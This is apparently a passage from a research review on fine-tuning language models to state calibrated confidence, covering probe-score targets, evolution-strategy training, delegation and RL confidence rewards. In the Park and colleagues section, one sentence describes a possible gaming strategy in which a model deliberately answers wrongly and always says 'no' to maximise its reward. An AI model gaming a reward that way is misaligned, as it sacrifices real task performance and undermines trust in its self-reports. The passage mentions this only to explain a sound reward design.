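Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, compared training targets for models that reason before answering. They had each model write 20 solutions to each TriviaQA training question, each ending with a stated confidence. They then applied a probe to the activations just before the final answer and replaced every mention of the confidence in the solution with the probe's score. A second model rejected solutions whose wording no longer fitted the number, such as "definitely true" next to a confidence of 35. Xi and colleagues then fine-tuned the base model of the same family on 10,000 of the remaining solutions.

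The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B. The last two columns are averages over three other sets of factual questions.

| Confidence in the training solutions | AUROC2, TriviaQA | AUROC2, other sets | ECE, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 0.825 | 0.715 | 0.542 |
| The model's original ratings | 0.814 | 0.723 | 0.522 |
| Share of right answers to the question | 0.878 | 0.747 | 0.227 |
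| Probe score for the solution | 0.928 | 0.783 | 0.113 |
| Average probe score for the question | 0.930 | 0.785 | 0.099 |

Training on solutions with the original ratings hardly changed anything, so most of the improvement came from the new confidence targets. Training Ministral-3-8B with probe scores as targets also raised its AUROC2 from 0.669 to 0.887 on TriviaQA and from 0.636 to 0.783 on the other sets.

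Probe scores worked better as targets than the share of right answers, even though that share more accurately estimates how often the model gets a question right. If retraining mainly taught the model which questions are hard, the more accurate targets should have worked better. Xi and colleagues suggest the model can learn to predict probe scores because the scores depend on information already in its hidden state. The share of right answers also reflects variation that the hidden state does not encode, which the model can only memorise question by question.

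Xi and colleagues tested whether the ranking of the targets mattered by combining the probe's ranking of the training solutions with the values of the accuracy targets. ECE on the other sets fell from 0.228 to 0.145. The reverse combination, which used the accuracy ranking and the probe's values, gave an ECE of 0.233. These results are some of the best evidence that retraining draws on information the model already has.

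That information seems to be more about the question than the individual answer. Giving every solution to a question the same target worked slightly better than using each solution's own probe score as its target. Among solutions to the same question, the probe's AUROC2 was only 0.650 for Qwen and 0.637 for Ministral.

Xi and colleagues repeated the training on MMLU, showing the answer options in different orders. On MMLU-Pro, which was not in the training data, the retrained Qwen's stated confidence had an AUROC2 of 0.843, compared with 0.828 for the original model's probe. But when the original model chose the same wrong answer in every order, the probe still gave that answer an average score of 0.67. Neither the probe nor the retrained model detected these errors, so better access to the internal signal would not help with them.

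### Training on yes-or-no reports

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) trained models without a probe or confidence targets. Each model answered a TriviaQA question and, in a separate conversation, said "yes" or "no" to whether it knew the answer. It earned one point if its answer was right and another if its "yes" or "no" matched whether the answer was right. Without the point for right answers, a model could earn the maximum by deliberately answering wrongly and always saying "no".

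The training method is an evolution strategy, which needs no gradients. At each step, Park and colleagues made N copies of the model, added random noise ε to the weights θ of each copy, and scored the copies. They then moved the original weights towards the noise that had produced high scores:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N}\left(\hat F_1\epsilon_1 + \hat F_2\epsilon_2 + \dots + \hat F_N\epsilon_N\right),$$

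where α sets the size of the step and F̂ is a copy's score relative to the average, in standard deviations. The table shows accuracy and type-2 d' on TriviaQA before and after training. Type-2 d' is z(HR2) − z(FAR2), where the rates are the shares of right and wrong answers that the model claimed to know.

| Tuned model | Accuracy | Type-2 d' |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 43% → 42% | 0.20 → 0.93 |
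| Qwen2.5-3B | 36% → 51% | 0.29 → 1.02 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50% → 61% | 0.64 → 0.94 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 47% → 56% | 0.04 → 0.92 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54% → 56% | 0.20 → 0.89 |

The smallest Qwen model shows the improvement most clearly because its accuracy hardly changed. Before training, it claimed to know the answer to 58% of the questions it got right and 50% of those it got wrong. After training, the first figure was still 58%, but the second had fallen to 23%.

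Park and colleagues chose type-2 d' over meta-d' because their questions were open-ended. They say type-2 d' controls for bias, but it changes with the cutoff for high confidence even in an ideal observer. The improvement also appears in AUROC2, calculated from the probabilities of "yes" and "no", which rose to about 0.75 in all three Qwen models.

In the smallest model, applying only the largest 10% of the weight changes raised type-2 d' from 0.20 to 0.75, which was most of the gain from the full update. This is consistent with retraining restoring access to information the model already had, but a small update could also add a simple new rule.

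### Instruction tuning and decisions to delegate

All these experiments trained the model specifically to report its confidence. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* also examines ordinary instruction tuning, in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers compared the model's stated confidence with its uncertainty over the answer options, measured separately while it answered the same questions directly. The two matched better than chance in the base model, more closely after instruction tuning, and more closely still after further training with LoRA.

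This finding is evidence that tuning does not always separate stated confidence from the model's internal signals. The researchers propose that training directs a weak existing signal into the model's reports. After training, the activations at the point where the model reports its confidence contained more information about its uncertainty over the options. Changing activations along the relevant directions altered the reports but largely preserved accuracy.

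However, the study compares stated confidence with the model's uncertainty, not with whether its answers are right. A model that puts all its probability on a wrong option would match its uncertainty perfectly by stating 100% confidence. Instruction tuning may therefore have made stated confidence match the answer probabilities more closely without making it much better at identifying errors.

The researchers also trained the model on the Delegate Game, in which it either answers a question or delegates it to someone else. The training examples contained only these decisions, not confidence ratings, yet the model's stated confidence came to match its uncertainty better. Practice at writing numbers cannot explain this gain, so the decisions and the ratings probably draw on some of the same information.

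Other studies also suggest a link between the two. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) introduced the Delegate Game and found that a model's decisions to delegate in most cases tracked its uncertainty more closely than its stated confidence did. *Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B* identifies directions in the activations that track uncertainty across question sets, both when the model states its confidence and when it decides whether to delegate. Steering along them changed how often the model delegated.

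The shared information may be about the model's commitment to an answer rather than its errors. Kumaran found that stated confidence predicts whether a model will stand by an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. Training a model to delegate could strengthen this commitment and so change its confidence ratings. To test this, researchers would have to measure how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones before and after the delegation training.

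### Reinforcement learning with a confidence reward

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used reinforcement learning to train stated confidence. If the model states confidence p, it earns 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. When the chance of being right is q, the expected reward is

$$q(2p-p^2)-(1-q)p^2 = 2pq-p^2,$$

which is highest when p equals q. The reward therefore encourages the model to state its true chance of being right.

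ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose only slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166. A model with this accuracy that gave every answer 36% confidence would score 0.230, so the trained ratings carried information about which answers were right.

The training left the overall structure of the activations mostly unchanged, and Guo and colleagues conclude that it sharpened a confidence signal already present in the model. When they instead trained the model to insert a marker of uncertainty while reasoning, the late layers changed more. Learning to flag doubtful steps may therefore require more new computation than learning to rate a finished answer. But similar activations before and after training don't prove that the original model already had the same information about its errors, because a small change can still add new information.

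### Transfer to new subjects and formats

The effect of training on probe scores extended to other factual questions. AUROC2 after training with Cacioli's method was 0.757 on Natural Questions and 0.834 on PopQA. Both datasets resemble TriviaQA, however, so a model could apply much of what it had learned about which trivia questions are hard.

*Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (Steyvers, Belem and Smyth, 2025) tested larger changes of subject and format. The researchers trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on general knowledge, mathematics and trivia, then tested them on common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), medicine (MetaMedQA) and law (LegalBench). One version of each model learned to rate its confidence in single answers, another learned to choose which of two questions it was more likely to get right, and a third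 learned both. The table shows the AUROC2 of GPT-4.1-mini's ratings for single answers.

| Training | Misconceptions | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Ratings | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Comparisons | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Both | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.66 |

Training on ratings raised AUROC2 by an average of 0.17 on new questions from the training subjects. Accuracy on those subjects hardly changed, so it cannot explain the gain. Training on ratings also helped on all three new subjects, though less. But training on comparisons did not improve the ratings, and training on ratings did not reliably improve the comparisons.

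If the models rated and compared by simply reading the same internal signal, training on one task should help with the other. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the models learned rating and comparing as separate routines. This is evidence for a partly new skill, although the models might also have learned separate ways of reading the same signal. Training on both tasks improved the ratings further in both models, but it improved the comparisons only in GPT-4.1-mini and made them worse in Llama.

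Another of their experiments supports the restored-access explanation. Their confidence targets came from how often a model's repeated answers agreed, which requires no answer key. They then used correctness labels to convert the agreement scores into calibrated ratings. Without this conversion, AUROC2 was just as high but ECE was worse by 0.27, so the labels were needed to correct the scale of the ratings but not to improve their ranking. The ranking came from the model's own behaviour, though the model may have learned to predict that behaviour from features of the questions.

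Calibration also transfers unevenly across tasks. *Rewarding Doubt* (Stangel, Bani-Harouni and colleagues, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning on confidence improved calibration on tasks outside the training data. In *Confidence is Not Universal* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026), training transferred among reasoning tasks, but no single calibration method worked for both reasoning tasks and tasks of retrieving or copying information.

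Changing the format gave mixed evidence in the evolution experiment. Park and colleagues told the trained models to write "I don't know" when they did not know an answer, a format absent from their training. They counted how often a model's correctness, its earlier yes-or-no report and its use of "I don't know" all agreed. Agreement rose from 29% to 60% in Qwen2.5-3B and from 35% to 55% in Qwen2.5-7B. This count does not correct for bias. Given its accuracy, Qwen2.5-7B would have scored 61% by always claiming to know and never writing "I don't know".

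Their test with invented facts is more informative. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B half of the question-answer pairs from a collection about fictional events, and it then answered about half of the questions correctly. They then used only TriviaQA to train it to report its knowledge. Its type-2 d' on the fictional questions rose from 0.20 to 0.65, while its accuracy stayed at about 51%.

A memorised list of hard topics cannot explain the gain, because TriviaQA contains no information about which fictional facts the model had learned. The model must have used some trace of its earlier training. It may only have recognised the questions it had studied, which were probably the ones it could answer. That recognition is useful self-knowledge, but it would not help a model notice a mistake in its answer to a question it had studied.

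Retraining could also show whether post-training makes the internal signal harder to report. Researchers would give the base and tuned versions the same confidence training and compare how many examples each needed. Xi and colleagues ran a similar comparison, training both the base and reasoning versions of Qwen3-14B. The base version reached an AUROC2 of 0.928 on TriviaQA and 0.783 on the other question sets, and the reasoning version reached 0.926 and 0.774. Training therefore worked almost as well on the reasoning version. However, the targets for both versions came from a probe on the reasoning version, so the comparison doesn't show how well the base model could have learned to report its own signal.
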